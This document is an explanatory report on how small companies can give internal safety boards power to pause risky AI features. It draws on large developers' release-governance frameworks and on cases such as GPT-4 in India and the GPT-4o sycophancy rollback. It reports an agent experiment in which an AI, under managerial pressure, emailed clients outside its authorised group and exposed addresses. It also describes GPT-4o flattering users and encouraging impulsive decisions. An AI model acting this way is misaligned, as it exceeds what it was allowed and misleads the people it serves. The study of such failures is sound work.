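# Internal safety boards in small companies: giving a review group the power to pause risky AI features

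## What is an internal safety board, and what does it mean to pause a feature?

An internal safety board is a small group inside a company that reviews risky AI features before release. An AI feature is any function of a product that uses an AI model, whether the company built the model or rents it from a supplier. The board looks at what the feature can do, who will use it and what could go wrong. If the board has the authority, it can also pause the feature, which means the company may not release it, or must switch it off, until stated conditions are met.

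Most writing on the subject deals with ethics boards, which have a broader role than safety boards. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) defines an ethics board as "a collective body intended to promote an organization's ethical behavior" and lists six jobs it could do, from advising the directors to protecting whistleblowers. A safety board mainly does one of these jobs, overseeing releases. This is a good one to choose because Schuett and colleagues count the decision to release among the most important points at which anyone can step in.

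The example from here on is an invented company of twelve people that sells booking software to medical clinics. It wants to add an assistant that answers patients' messages and can move or cancel appointments. (Software that uses a model to take actions as well as write text is called an agent.) Who decides whether to release it?

### The bodies around it

The directors are probably not the right group to review AI features and decide when to pause them. As the company's legal board, they oversee the chief executive, set strategy and can replace senior managers, and much of what they know about the product comes from those managers. At the booking company, they might be the founder and two investors who meet every quarter. Someone needs to read the assistant's test results between those meetings, and the directors won't be doing that.

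An outside ethics council brings in the views of people who don't work at the company. Google set one up in 2019, with eight members, and dissolved it after eight days. Schuett and colleagues point to resistance over some of the members. Candelon, Evgeniou and Courtaux (2022), in *Your business needs an A.I. watchdog*, blame the council's design. Google wanted four meetings a year from unpaid members, and it wasn't clear which projects they would look at or which executive would act on their recommendations. Both explanations can be true. But a council that meets four times a year is little use for reviewing a feature due out next week, regardless of its members.

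A legal compliance check determines whether the company is breaking a law or falling short of a standard, not whether the feature will hurt someone. For example, a certificate for ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI, shows that an organisation has processes for governing AI. But *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) explains that the standard doesn't specify what any particular product must do. The booking company could hold the certificate and still ship an assistant that cancels the wrong appointments.

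Then there is the testing team, which produces evidence. Suppose it finds that the assistant mishandles one urgent message in two hundred. Is that acceptable? No test can answer that, and somebody has to. (In a company of twelve, the tester may well sit on the safety board too. Those are still two jobs.)

### Advice, required approval and veto

How much power a safety board has depends on what happens when it disagrees with the people who want to ship.

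When a safety board advises, it recommends a course of action and someone else decides. For example, the board might say, "We think the assistant should wait until a receptionist confirms each cancellation, but it's the founder's call."

With required approval, nothing goes out without a yes: "No clinic gets the assistant until the safety board approves it."

A safety board with a veto can stop a release that others want, such as an assistant due to launch on Thursday.

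Required approval and a veto differ in what happens when the safety board does nothing. If the company requires approval, the assistant can't ship until the safety board approves it. If the safety board has only a veto, the assistant ships unless someone objects in time, so the members have to know about the release beforehand. This difference matters more in a small company, where everyone on the safety board has another job and things get missed.

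Candelon and colleagues think advice alone is too weak. They want the head of the review committee to sign off on every AI project and the committee to hold a veto. They model this on risk officers in banks, and their view rests on consulting experience, without figures to support it. Schuett and colleagues are more guarded. They say that how far a review reduces risk depends on the members' expertise and resources as well as on whether their decisions are binding. Not all of the biggest companies give their review groups binding power. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers the gravest risks of its models, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leadership approves or rejects them.

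### Go, no-go and pause

All of this leads to a go/no-go decision on whether to release the feature. Often the useful answer is to release it only with certain safeguards in place. A safeguard is a measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe. For the booking assistant, a filter could pass any message about symptoms to a nurse, and a receptionist could confirm each cancellation.

Safeguards don't remove all of the risk. The filter will miss some messages, and the receptionist will stop reading the confirmation prompts after clicking "confirm" forty times. The risk that remains is called the residual risk, and the safety board decides whether to accept it. The board has to weigh how likely the remaining harm is and how bad it would be, given how well the safeguards really work, which is usually worse than the plan assumed. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies the same rule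 to models. If the residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, the company does not deploy the model unless it adds measures that reduce the risk enough. "Acceptable" is still a judgement, which a small company has to make for itself.

A pause differs from a cancellation because it comes with a condition for lifting it, such as "not until the filter catches the test messages it missed." If the board says only "not yet," the team doesn't know what it has to fix.

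Pausing a feature before release is usually less disruptive than pausing it afterward. No patient depends on the assistant yet, so the pause only delays the launch and perhaps means an awkward call to a clinic that expected it this month. However, the board has to base its decision on tests and guesswork.

When a feature is switched off after release, there is better evidence for the decision than there was before release, because real people have used the feature. But some of the harm may already have happened, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. Switching the feature off can also cause harm. For example, a clinic that cut its reception hours because of the assistant would be left with a queue of unanswered messages.

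Pausing a feature also requires a working switch. Engineers use a feature flag, a software switch that turns a feature on or off for some or all users without a new release. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a paper on AI agents in small and medium-sized companies, includes a kill switch in its minimum set of governance measures. A company without one can decide to pause a live feature and then need days to work out how.

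### What a small company controls

A large developer can pause the training of the model itself, which a company that rents its model, like the booking company, cannot do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the company's latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI had just had a security incident and had early signs that its upcoming model Astra might be dangerously good at hacking.

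Most small companies rent their AI models. ACT's *U.S. 2025 Small Tech Business AI Survey Findings* (2025) cover 516 American technology firms with at most 250 employees. Of those that develop AI products, 66% used OpenAI's models, with Microsoft and Google close behind, and 20% used custom models of their own (firms could give several answers). The investment firm ICONIQ's *State of AI 2026* reports a similar pattern among AI companies more generally, with licensed access to other companies' models the most used type. But in earlier surveys of AI start-ups, summarised in *Understanding How Startups Use AI* (2025), 83% of respondents trained models on their customers' data, and a company that does this has more to review than the booking company.

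A renter writes the prompt (the instructions sent to the model with each request) and chooses which tools the model can use and what data it can reach. The renter also decides who gets the feature and how fast it rolls out.

That may sound like the small stuff. An experiment by Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, suggests otherwise. Voroshilov simulated a Hong Kong asset manager with 38 staff and gave an agent the job of emailing quarterly updates to clients. Of the 415 people in the made-up database, 14 were eligible. A simulated manager then sent six messages complaining about the low numbers, without ever telling the agent to break a rule. When the prompt spelled out who was eligible, the agent wrote to people outside that group in 4 of 15 runs. When the prompt mentioned only that the agent helps with client communications and quarterly reporting, it did so in 13 of 15,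 and in the worst run it reached 220 people. The model was the same both times. (The paper's abstract gives 2 of 15 for the better case, but that figure belongs to a milder test with three messages.)

Voroshilov also tried four controls: a stated purpose, restricted tool access, a log, and a check before each action. Together they eliminated unlawful contact in every run, and the agent still did its job. The test covered one imaginary firm and mostly one model, so the results don't reliably predict rates elsewhere. Still, a company that rents its AI can apply all four controls itself.

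The same freedom can make things worse, because modifying a supplier's model can weaken its safety features, sometimes by accident. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) calls anyone who modifies another company's model a "downstream developer", whether they do it by fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) or by scaffolding (building software around the model). After such changes, the supplier's safety tests aren't enough to show that the booking assistant is safe. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), which sets out a way to test finished applications, presents the company's tests as a complement to the supplier's, not a replacement.

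### Who is there to do it

The other difference is staffing. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos studied a start-up with about ten staff in development and related roles, where Jarvers was the AI governance officer. The company's leadership allowed the team only 90 minutes to work through the requirements of the EU's AI Act. Afterwards, seven of the eight participants agreed that governance competes with product improvements for time and resources. The company was presumably better prepared than most, since it had a governance officer and two ISO certificates. They write that in small businesses without such a role, decisions on how to apply the rules fall to "whoever can spare the time".

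ACT's figures are consistent with this. About 38% of the firms had a written AI policy, and another 34% gave informal guidance. Within those two groups, 70% left oversight to the IT team. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Maturity in Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises* (2026) likewise describes small firms as approaching responsible AI through principles and pragmatism, typically without a formal oversight body.

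The people who build a feature often also check it. At the booking company, one engineer might write the assistant's prompt, test it and demonstrate it to a clinic in the same week. The founder, who makes all the other decisions, also decides whether to launch it, having already promised it to the clinic. Nobody without a stake in the launch reviews the assistant, even though no one is being reckless.

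More money and staff would only partly fix this. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who do this work in companies. It finds more formal roles and oversight boards than a few years ago, but more than 120 papers report that companies often put the work behind other AI development. For small firms that can't afford their own board, *SCOR* (2025) proposes ethics boards shared by several firms. That would cut the cost, but a shared board would know each product less well and be harder to convene at short notice. Three colleagues in one office can meet the same day, which is one of the few advantages a small company has here.

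### Which harms are at stake

The harms such a company can cause are ordinary in scale but serious for the person affected. The booking assistant could give a vulnerable user bad advice, such as telling a patient with chest pain that the next free slot is on Thursday. It could also leak data. In some of Voroshilov's runs, without any pressure from the manager, the agent put up to fifty clients' addresses in one visible field, so every recipient could see the others. The emails to ineligible people in the same experiment are an example of a third harm, unauthorised action.

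An AI system can discriminate without anyone asking it to. Candelon and colleagues describe a drugstore chain whose AI system ranked neighbourhoods by expected profit and kept recommending closures in areas with large minority and low-income populations until management intervened. The makers of a small photo-editing app that rents an image model may find that users upload pictures of people they know and ask for sexual images of them.

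The large developers wrote their frameworks for catastrophic harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. It tracks three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. OpenAI still uses the framework, and in *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, applied it to rate Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. The newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published in May to show how it meets Californian and European rules, has a lower threshold, but it still starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident.

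The case of the patient with chest pain falls far below both thresholds. OpenAI deliberately set the threshold in the *Preparedness Framework* high so that the most severe risks get attention to match, and it handles many lesser harms through other parts of its safety work. The booking company has no other safety work, so if it copied either threshold into its own rules, its safety board would never have a reason to meet.

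## How do the larger developers' review bodies work, and who can stop a release?

The booking company can't use OpenAI's thresholds, but it can learn from how OpenAI and other large developers decide on a release. Somebody prepares the evidence, somebody reviews it, somebody decides, and there may be somebody who can reverse the decision. In a company of twelve, the founder could do all four jobs.

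*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, compares the safety policies that developers publish for their most capable models. It lists internal and external oversight among the elements the policies share. The policies have much less in common on who can stop a release.

### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

Before OpenAI releases a model that could plausibly be dangerous in one of the areas it tracks, such as hacking, it first runs automated tests and compares the scores with thresholds it set beforehand. Staff compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across the company.

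The group then judges whether the model has crossed one of the thresholds in the *Preparedness Framework*. A test score above the mark isn't enough to decide this, because the test might be poor. If the group can't tell, it can ask for a deeper investigation, such as a laboratory study or having experts try to get dangerous help from the model. It can also ask outside specialists for an independent opinion on the evidence. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI reports that it has treated some models as over a threshold because it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence that they were.

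A small company should copy the larger developers' practice of setting pass marks before testing, which takes almost no effort. Suppose the booking company writes down in March that the assistant must forward at least 198 of 200 urgent test messages to a nurse, and in April it forwards 193. Somebody will say that 193 is pretty good, and without the March number they would probably persuade the others.

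All of this depends on having people to run the tests. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Whoever is right, a small company is far more exposed to losing its testers. If the booking company's only tester moves to another project, its safety board can still meet but will have no test results to review.

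If a model has crossed a threshold, the Safety Advisory Group also reviews a report on the safeguards. The group can find the safeguards good enough and recommend release, ask for more tests of how well they work, or find that they fall short and recommend stronger safeguards or a different kind of release.

The list doesn't include a flat refusal. Even the most negative finding comes with a possible route to release, and OpenAI wants the group's recommendations to be as targeted and undisruptive as they can be while still dealing with the risk. This is reasonable in that a pause needs a condition for lifting it anyway. At the booking company, the board might recommend launching at one clinic and letting the assistant move appointments but not cancel them. But reviewers may start to feel obliged to find a way to approve every release, so a small company should let its safety board say that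 it doesn't know of any safeguard that would be enough.

### Who decides at OpenAI

The chair of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes any final decisions for the group, so it doesn't need a majority to reach a position. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the chair and all the members. Members serve renewable one-year terms, and OpenAI expects the chair to rotate too. It wants fresh views in the group while keeping some members who remember earlier reviews.

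Leadership then makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk on the company's behalf. It can even decide without the group, so the group can't stop a release. OpenAI says the group has no power to "filibuster", meaning to block a decision by prolonging the debate.

There is a decent argument for this arrangement. A review group shouldn't be able to block a launch simply by failing to meet. At OpenAI, the person who accepts the risk also has to find the money for the safeguards, and responsibility for the risk belongs with that person. But the chief executive picks the reviewers and their chair, and can ignore their recommendations. A member who thinks a launch is a mistake has to convince the chief executive, who may already have announced it.

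The group has some influence of its own. When it's unclear whether the framework covers a model, the group makes the final decision, so a product team can't skip the review by calling its model a minor update. OpenAI also promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive material, so a chief executive who rejects the group's advice may have to explain that choice to the staff.

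If OpenAI's understanding of a model's safety suddenly changes, the group can fast-track a report while its chair works with leadership on an immediate response. A small company hardly needs a separate emergency procedure, but it does need to know who can act if two of its three reviewers are away.

### Who can overrule OpenAI's chief executive

OpenAI's directors can stop a release. In May 2024 they formed a Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations on safety, with the first set due in 90 days (OpenAI, 2024). Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of the four directors leading it, which is awkward for a committee that is supposed to check his decisions.

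In September 2024, OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that its safety committee would become independent. Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were the chief executive of Quora, a retired army general and a former general counsel of Sony. Altman was no longer a member. Leadership briefs the committee on the safety tests for major releases, and the committee, along with the full board, can delay a release until OpenAI has dealt with the safety concerns.

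That is a real power to pause, but it's unclear who holds it. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the committee can review decisions and demand reports, while the full board can reverse a decision or order a different course. Neither text makes clear whether the committee could delay a launch without the other directors.

The framework's decision-making rules also include no step for the Safety Advisory Group to take its case to the directors after leadership overrules it, so the directors have to notice the disagreement or ask about it. A small company can close this gap with a one-sentence rule that the directors get an email the same day if the founder overrides the safety board.

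Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation controls the company, and the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board. Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026. He led research at OpenAI until 2021 on getting AI systems to behave as intended, and later advised the US government on testing them. According to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, he gets a seat on the nonprofit's board but is only a non-voting observer on the company's, though Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reports that he is joining both boards.

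In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) writes that the AI industry, including OpenAI, isn't on track to reduce the risk of a catastrophic loss of control to an acceptable level. Having said so publicly presumably makes it easier to object in a meeting. But one appointment can't show that the committee will use its power, and Christiano wants outsiders to judge AI developers by behaviour and results they can verify.

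Most small companies couldn't recruit a committee like this one, but they might find one person who understands the product, owns no shares and will take a call when the founder and the safety board disagree.

### What OpenAI added in 2026

The *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 keeps OpenAI's chain of decisions the same and adds some legal duties. The directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversee the risks for EU purposes. OpenAI sends material changes to the framework to these directors and to the Safety and Security Committee, and publishes the changes, with reasons, within 30 days.

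OpenAI writes down why it considers a model's residual risk acceptable and what could foreseeably make that reasoning fail, which is more useful for a small company. An approval for the booking assistant might note that it assumes a receptionist confirms every cancellation. If a busy clinic later asks to turn the confirmations off, the approval no longer applies and the assistant goes back for review, even if nobody remembers the board's reasoning.

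OpenAI's fastest procedure for stopping work doesn't require teams to wait for leadership. In August 2026 OpenAI described a new system that monitors its models during training and testing. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish that it's a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

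This applies to work inside the company, not to product launches, and it's expensive. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. A small company won't build anything like it, but it can have the same rule about doubt, under which whoever is on duty may switch the feature off without first proving that something is wrong.

OpenAI plans to revise the *Preparedness Framework* to take in these newer safeguards.

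### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies on an individual officer rather than a group like OpenAI's. Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from July 2026, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive approve risk reports and deployment plans. They then inform the directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members elect some of the directors and have no financial stake in the company.

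On paper, this arrangement is stronger than OpenAI's because a release needs two approvals, the officer can withhold one of them, and no committee has to schedule a meeting.

A lot depends on who the officer is. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the role to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, who took over from another co-founder. A co-founder is harder to pressure than a recently hired compliance manager, but also has a stake in the company's growth and another demanding job. Small companies face the same trade-off, because the people with enough standing to say no to the founder are usually the ones who gain most from the launch.

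The directors and the trust must explicitly approve a release, not just be informed of it, when the case for it rests mainly on a comparison with competitors' risk. The argument in such cases is roughly that a rival's model can already do the same damage, so releasing another one changes very little. That is sometimes true, but every company can say it about the others, and if they all do, standards fall even though no one decided to lower them.

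OpenAI's rules let it relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must rigorously confirm the facts and publicly acknowledge the change. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI's safeguards must still be more protective than the other developer's.

For a small company, Anthropic's rule is easier to use because it needs no estimate of overall risk. Sooner or later, the booking company's sales lead will point out that another booking app already lets its assistant cancel appointments unsupervised. That might be a good reason to relax, but the founder and the sales lead shouldn't be the only people deciding that.

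### Microsoft's two kinds of review

Microsoft carried out nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) between July 2025 and June 2026, according to its 2026 report on responsible AI. That is about ten every working day, too many for any group of senior people to read with care.

Microsoft has a central review before release and a separate Sensitive Uses review for the cases that concern it most. It did more than 450 Sensitive Uses reviews in the same twelve months. These cover AI that could affect someone's legal position or chances in life, injure them physically or psychologically, or threaten their human rights.

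In an older case, Microsoft reviewed Custom Neural Voice, its product for creating a synthetic version of a real person's voice. Publishers could use it for audiobooks, but fraudsters could also use it to impersonate a boss in a phone call to an accounts department. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said in 2022 that after the Sensitive Uses review, the company released the product but restricted which customers could have it and told them which uses were acceptable. It also added technical checks to help ensure that the speaker had taken part in creating the voice.

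This is Microsoft's account of its own process, so it can't show how much impersonation the restrictions prevented. But the reviewers found options between releasing to everyone and not releasing at all. The booking company could likewise offer its assistant only to clinics with a nurse on duty to take urgent messages.

Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025 leaves the final decision on the company's most capable models to executive officers or their delegates. They receive the test results with a recommendation, which must include arguments that the safeguards have lowered the risk enough and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Including the benefits is a good idea because reviewers who see only a list of risks will tend to say no, or get used to hearing that they don't understand the business. For example, the safety board should know if patients currently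 wait three days for a reply to a message.

A committee of Microsoft's directors oversees the whole programme. But reviews don't help if a product never reaches the reviewers. For example, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India before a review board it shared with OpenAI had approved the test.

### Google DeepMind and some smaller developers

Google DeepMind's review bodies are councils. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that has reached a dangerous level of capability can go on general release only after the appropriate governance body finds its safety case adequate. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. If the body makes no decision, the model can't go on general release.

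DeepMind's framework doesn't make clear who must approve the plan for dealing with a dangerous capability. It names three councils that might do so, joined by "and/or": DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Safety Compliance Council. A company the size of Google can probably sort that out internally, but in a small company, requiring approval from "the founder and/or the head of product" would lead each to assume the other had checked.

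The smaller developers that have published a review structure tend to keep it simple. Magic, a coding start-up with about two dozen employees, published an AGI Readiness Policy in the summer of 2024. Its engineers run the tests. If a model crosses the thresholds, they have to tell the company's leadership and directors immediately, and one member of staff reports to the directors every quarter. There is no review committee. That may be the honest choice with so few people, but it means that the people building the model also decide whether there's anything to report.

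G42, a large technology group in Abu Dhabi, has a governance board of only four members in its 2025 framework: the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. The board reviews risk assessments and oversees how the company runs its most capable models. All four members have risk or legal jobs, which keeps the board independent of the product teams. But none of them builds the systems, so they have to rely on others to explain how a safeguard works.

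At Naver, the South Korean internet company, the Future AI Center brings teams together to discuss risks, a working group chooses which issues to escalate, and the directors or their risk committee make the final decision. The working group filters out small questions, which lets the directors more realistically decide the large ones. The working group has more power than it appears to, because an issue it doesn't escalate never reaches the people who could stop the release.

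### What a company of 10 to 200 people can copy

Anthropic's requirement of two approvals is the part most worth copying. Even a company of ten can require approval from both the founder and one person who isn't building the feature. OpenAI's group is a poor model because the company's leadership can proceed without the group's approval. Under the same rule, a small company's safety board couldn't enforce a pause.

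Several of the other rules require only some writing. The company can set its pass marks before testing, record what each approval assumes, and require an extra signature when the main argument for approval is that a competitor already does the same thing. Letting the person on duty switch off a live feature takes only slightly more effort if the switch already exists.

Other parts need people whom a small company doesn't have. It can't keep a team whose only job is testing, or run separate councils for different kinds of risk. Rotating members every year makes sense when there are dozens of qualified leaders to choose from, but in a company of twelve it would soon put the engineer who wrote the assistant in charge of reviewing it. A company that ships one AI feature a quarter doesn't need Microsoft's two levels of review. One with 200 people and a dozen product teams may want a quick check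 that sends only the riskier features to the full safety board.

Whether a small company can form an independent committee of directors depends partly on its size. A company of 200 people may well have a director with no executive job who can hear an appeal, but the only directors of a ten-person company may be the founder and a relative.

The table compares the four large developers.

| Developer | Who prepares the evidence | Who reviews it | Who decides | Who stands above that decision |
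|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Staff who test the model and its safeguards | Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or a delegate, with or without the group's advice | The directors, who can reverse the decision. Their Safety and Security Committee can demand reports |
| Anthropic | Staff who write the risk reports | Responsible Scaling Officer | The officer and the chief executive, who both have to approve | The directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, who must approve any case that rests mainly on competitors' risk |
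| Microsoft | Product and model teams | Central reviewers, with a separate review for sensitive uses | For the most capable models, executive officers or their delegates | A committee of directors, which oversees the programme |
| Google DeepMind | Teams that test the model and write the safety case | One or more of three councils | The appropriate council | The AGI Safety Council, which periodically reviews how the company applies the framework |

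## When has an internal review stopped a release, and when has it been bypassed?

Most of the well-documented cases come from OpenAI, because its staff, former directors and opponents in court have talked about them in public. These cases show how people get around reviews, but they can't show how often reviews fail, because reviews that work quietly rarely make the news.

### Bypassed: GPT-4 in India

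In 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its search engine, Bing, on users in India. It ran on GPT-4, an OpenAI model that neither company had released yet, and the users didn't know.

The two companies already had a Deployment Safety Board to review such models. In a paper for the UK's 2023 AI safety summit, Microsoft wrote that the companies had established the board's processes in 2021. A model that crossed certain capability thresholds needed a review before its first release or its use in another product. For each review, staff documented the risks they had found and what they had done about them.

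The board apparently had no chance to do this before the India test. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told the *New York Times* in 2024 that he had heard Microsoft never got the board's approval. According to that report, which the NZ Herald also carried, the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely toward users. Kokotajlo said it then did nothing to stop a wider rollout. NeuronFeed reports that Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, also testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that the test came before the board's evaluation.

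Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz investigated the episode for *The New Yorker* in April 2026, drawing on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises their findings that OpenAI had advised against the test, that Microsoft went ahead without clearance, and that OpenAI's leadership didn't hear about it at the time. These details are hard to reconcile, since somebody at OpenAI must have known about the plan in order to advise against it. Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI director, found out informally after a directors' meeting in which Sam Altman, the chief executive, hadn't mentioned the test.

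So Microsoft made the decision, but these accounts don't identify the person or team that made it. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, described the incident as "kind of completely ignored". In 2024 a Microsoft spokesperson denied that the India tests had used any OpenAI model, and said that a predecessor of the board had approved GPT-4 before its first release in early 2023. After *The New Yorker* published its investigation, Microsoft confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 in India.

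Someone at Microsoft may have thought of this as a test rather than a release, but it made no difference to the people typing questions into Bing. The booking company might similarly consider a quick pilot at one friendly clinic too small to bring to the safety board. It should count any use by real patients as a release, including use through a partner that can independently turn the assistant on.

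### Unapproved: the features Helen Toner asked about

In late 2022 Altman told OpenAI's directors that a safety panel had approved features in a forthcoming model. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the documentation. The panel had not approved the most controversial features, according to Farrow's account in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*.

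The directors were poorly placed to catch this sort of thing. Toner has also said that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter (Fortune, 2024).

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a later model to skip the safety review. When a lawyer asked whether she thought Altman was telling the truth, she said "no", according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Musk's lawyer made much the same allegation about GPT-4 Turbo.

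Some caution is needed with the accounts of Toner, who voted to remove Altman in 2023, and Musk, who was suing him. According to AI Directory, Altman responded to *The New Yorker* in a blog post and acknowledged mistakes, including avoiding conflict in the 2023 dispute with the directors.

David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, testified for Musk's side at $1,500 an hour. According to Piedmont Exedra, he said directors can't accept a chief executive skipping a safety review, even if the model turns out to be safe. He was answering a hypothetical question, but his point is a good one. If a founder skips the review and nothing goes wrong, everyone at the company learns that the review is optional.

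Toner found the problem by asking for a document. A small company can make this check routine by treating a feature as approved only if there is a written approval that any director or employee can ask to see. This rule also protects honest founders. The booking company's founder might sincerely believe that the safety board had approved cancellations when one member had only nodded in the corridor.

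### Rushed: the launch of GPT-4o

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-4o in May 2024. The launch was the company's first big chance to apply its new rules for testing a model for catastrophic risks. OpenAI's leaders set the launch date, and the company invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. The testers had to fit their evaluations into a single week.

These details come from a *Washington Post* investigation that the Sun Journal republished. The preparedness team warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results. The testers expected the model to pass, so the schedule may not have changed the outcome. It is unclear what the group would have done with a bad result two days before the party.

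In April, the preparedness team's representative agreed on a fallback plan with Murati and other OpenAI leaders. If the tests turned up anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team also did dry runs and booked human testers in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

OpenAI launched the model on schedule. It's unclear from the *Post*'s account who gave the final approval. A spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. OpenAI committed to allowing more time in future. The preparedness team's representative thought a week was enough to complete the tests but didn't want to repeat the experience.

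The complaint resurfaced in 2026, when David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and argued in *The Atlantic* that the company rushes from one launch to the next without leaving enough time for care. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) also includes OpenAI's reply that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

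A small company can't always move a launch date, especially one set by contract, but it can copy the fallback plan. If the booking company has already reviewed a version of the assistant that answers questions about opening hours and has no access to the calendar, it can respond to a bad test result on Tuesday by launching that version on Thursday. The safety board will find it much easier to pause a feature if the clinic still gets a working assistant.

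### Overruled: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

A year later OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o that changed the model's personality and made better use of feedback from users. It combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the reviewers knew. The automated tests of the model's behaviour looked good. People also seemed to like the model in an A/B test, where a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. But some expert testers, who had spent time talking to the model, thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

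They hadn't identified the problem as sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. Some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk for a while and had researchers working on related problems, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy.

OpenAI then relied on the numbers and launched despite the testers' doubts. Its account says "we decided to launch" without naming a person or group, so it's impossible to tell whether anyone outside the product team considered those doubts.

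ChatGPT had around 500 million weekly users when the rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. The model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

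In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and didn't mention that testers had raised doubts before the launch. It disclosed those doubts in a second, longer account on May 2, where it called the launch "the wrong call".

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thinks the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and the A/B test over the people who had tried the model. He is probably right, and the A/B test was an especially poor way to settle the disagreement. People like flattery, so if a company trains a model partly on what users like and then checks the result by asking whether users like it, the check will miss the problem that the training caused.

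Whoever made the decision had some justification. Before many launches, a few testers probably have vague concerns while all the other results are good, and a company that stopped for every such concern would never release anything.

OpenAI nevertheless changed its rules on what can block a launch. The safety tests that could block one had mostly dealt with malicious users, while OpenAI had mainly used tests for problems such as deception and hallucination (making things up) to track progress. After the withdrawal, it committed to treating deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B test looks good. It also concluded that no launch is small and added tests for sycophancy.

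A small company has less data and relies even more on people trying the product. Suppose the receptionist who tests the booking assistant says its replies feel pushy. The safety board can hold the release for two days while someone reads fifty conversations to work out what the receptionist noticed, so it doesn't have to choose between ignoring the comment and cancelling the launch.

### Announced anyway: Axon's drones

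Axon, the company that makes Tasers, had an advisory AI ethics board of outside experts. For a while, the board influenced Axon's decisions. In 2019, Axon followed the board's recommendation not to put face recognition on police body cameras.

In June 2022, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it was developing Taser-equipped drones to station in schools. A few weeks earlier, a majority of its ethics board had recommended against a much narrower pilot, in which police would use such drones in limited circumstances. The board had never reviewed the plan for schools, and when its members learned of the coming announcement, they asked the company to pull back.

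Rick Smith, Axon's founder and chief executive, announced the project despite the ethics board's objections. Within days Axon paused it, and Smith said the announcement had been meant to start a conversation. Nine of the board's members, a majority, resigned.

It's hard to know whether to count this as a failure, since the drones didn't go into schools. But the pause came after a public outcry and the reviewers' resignations, and they couldn't resign again over a later product. Their formal power was limited to giving advice, so they had no other leverage when Smith disagreed.

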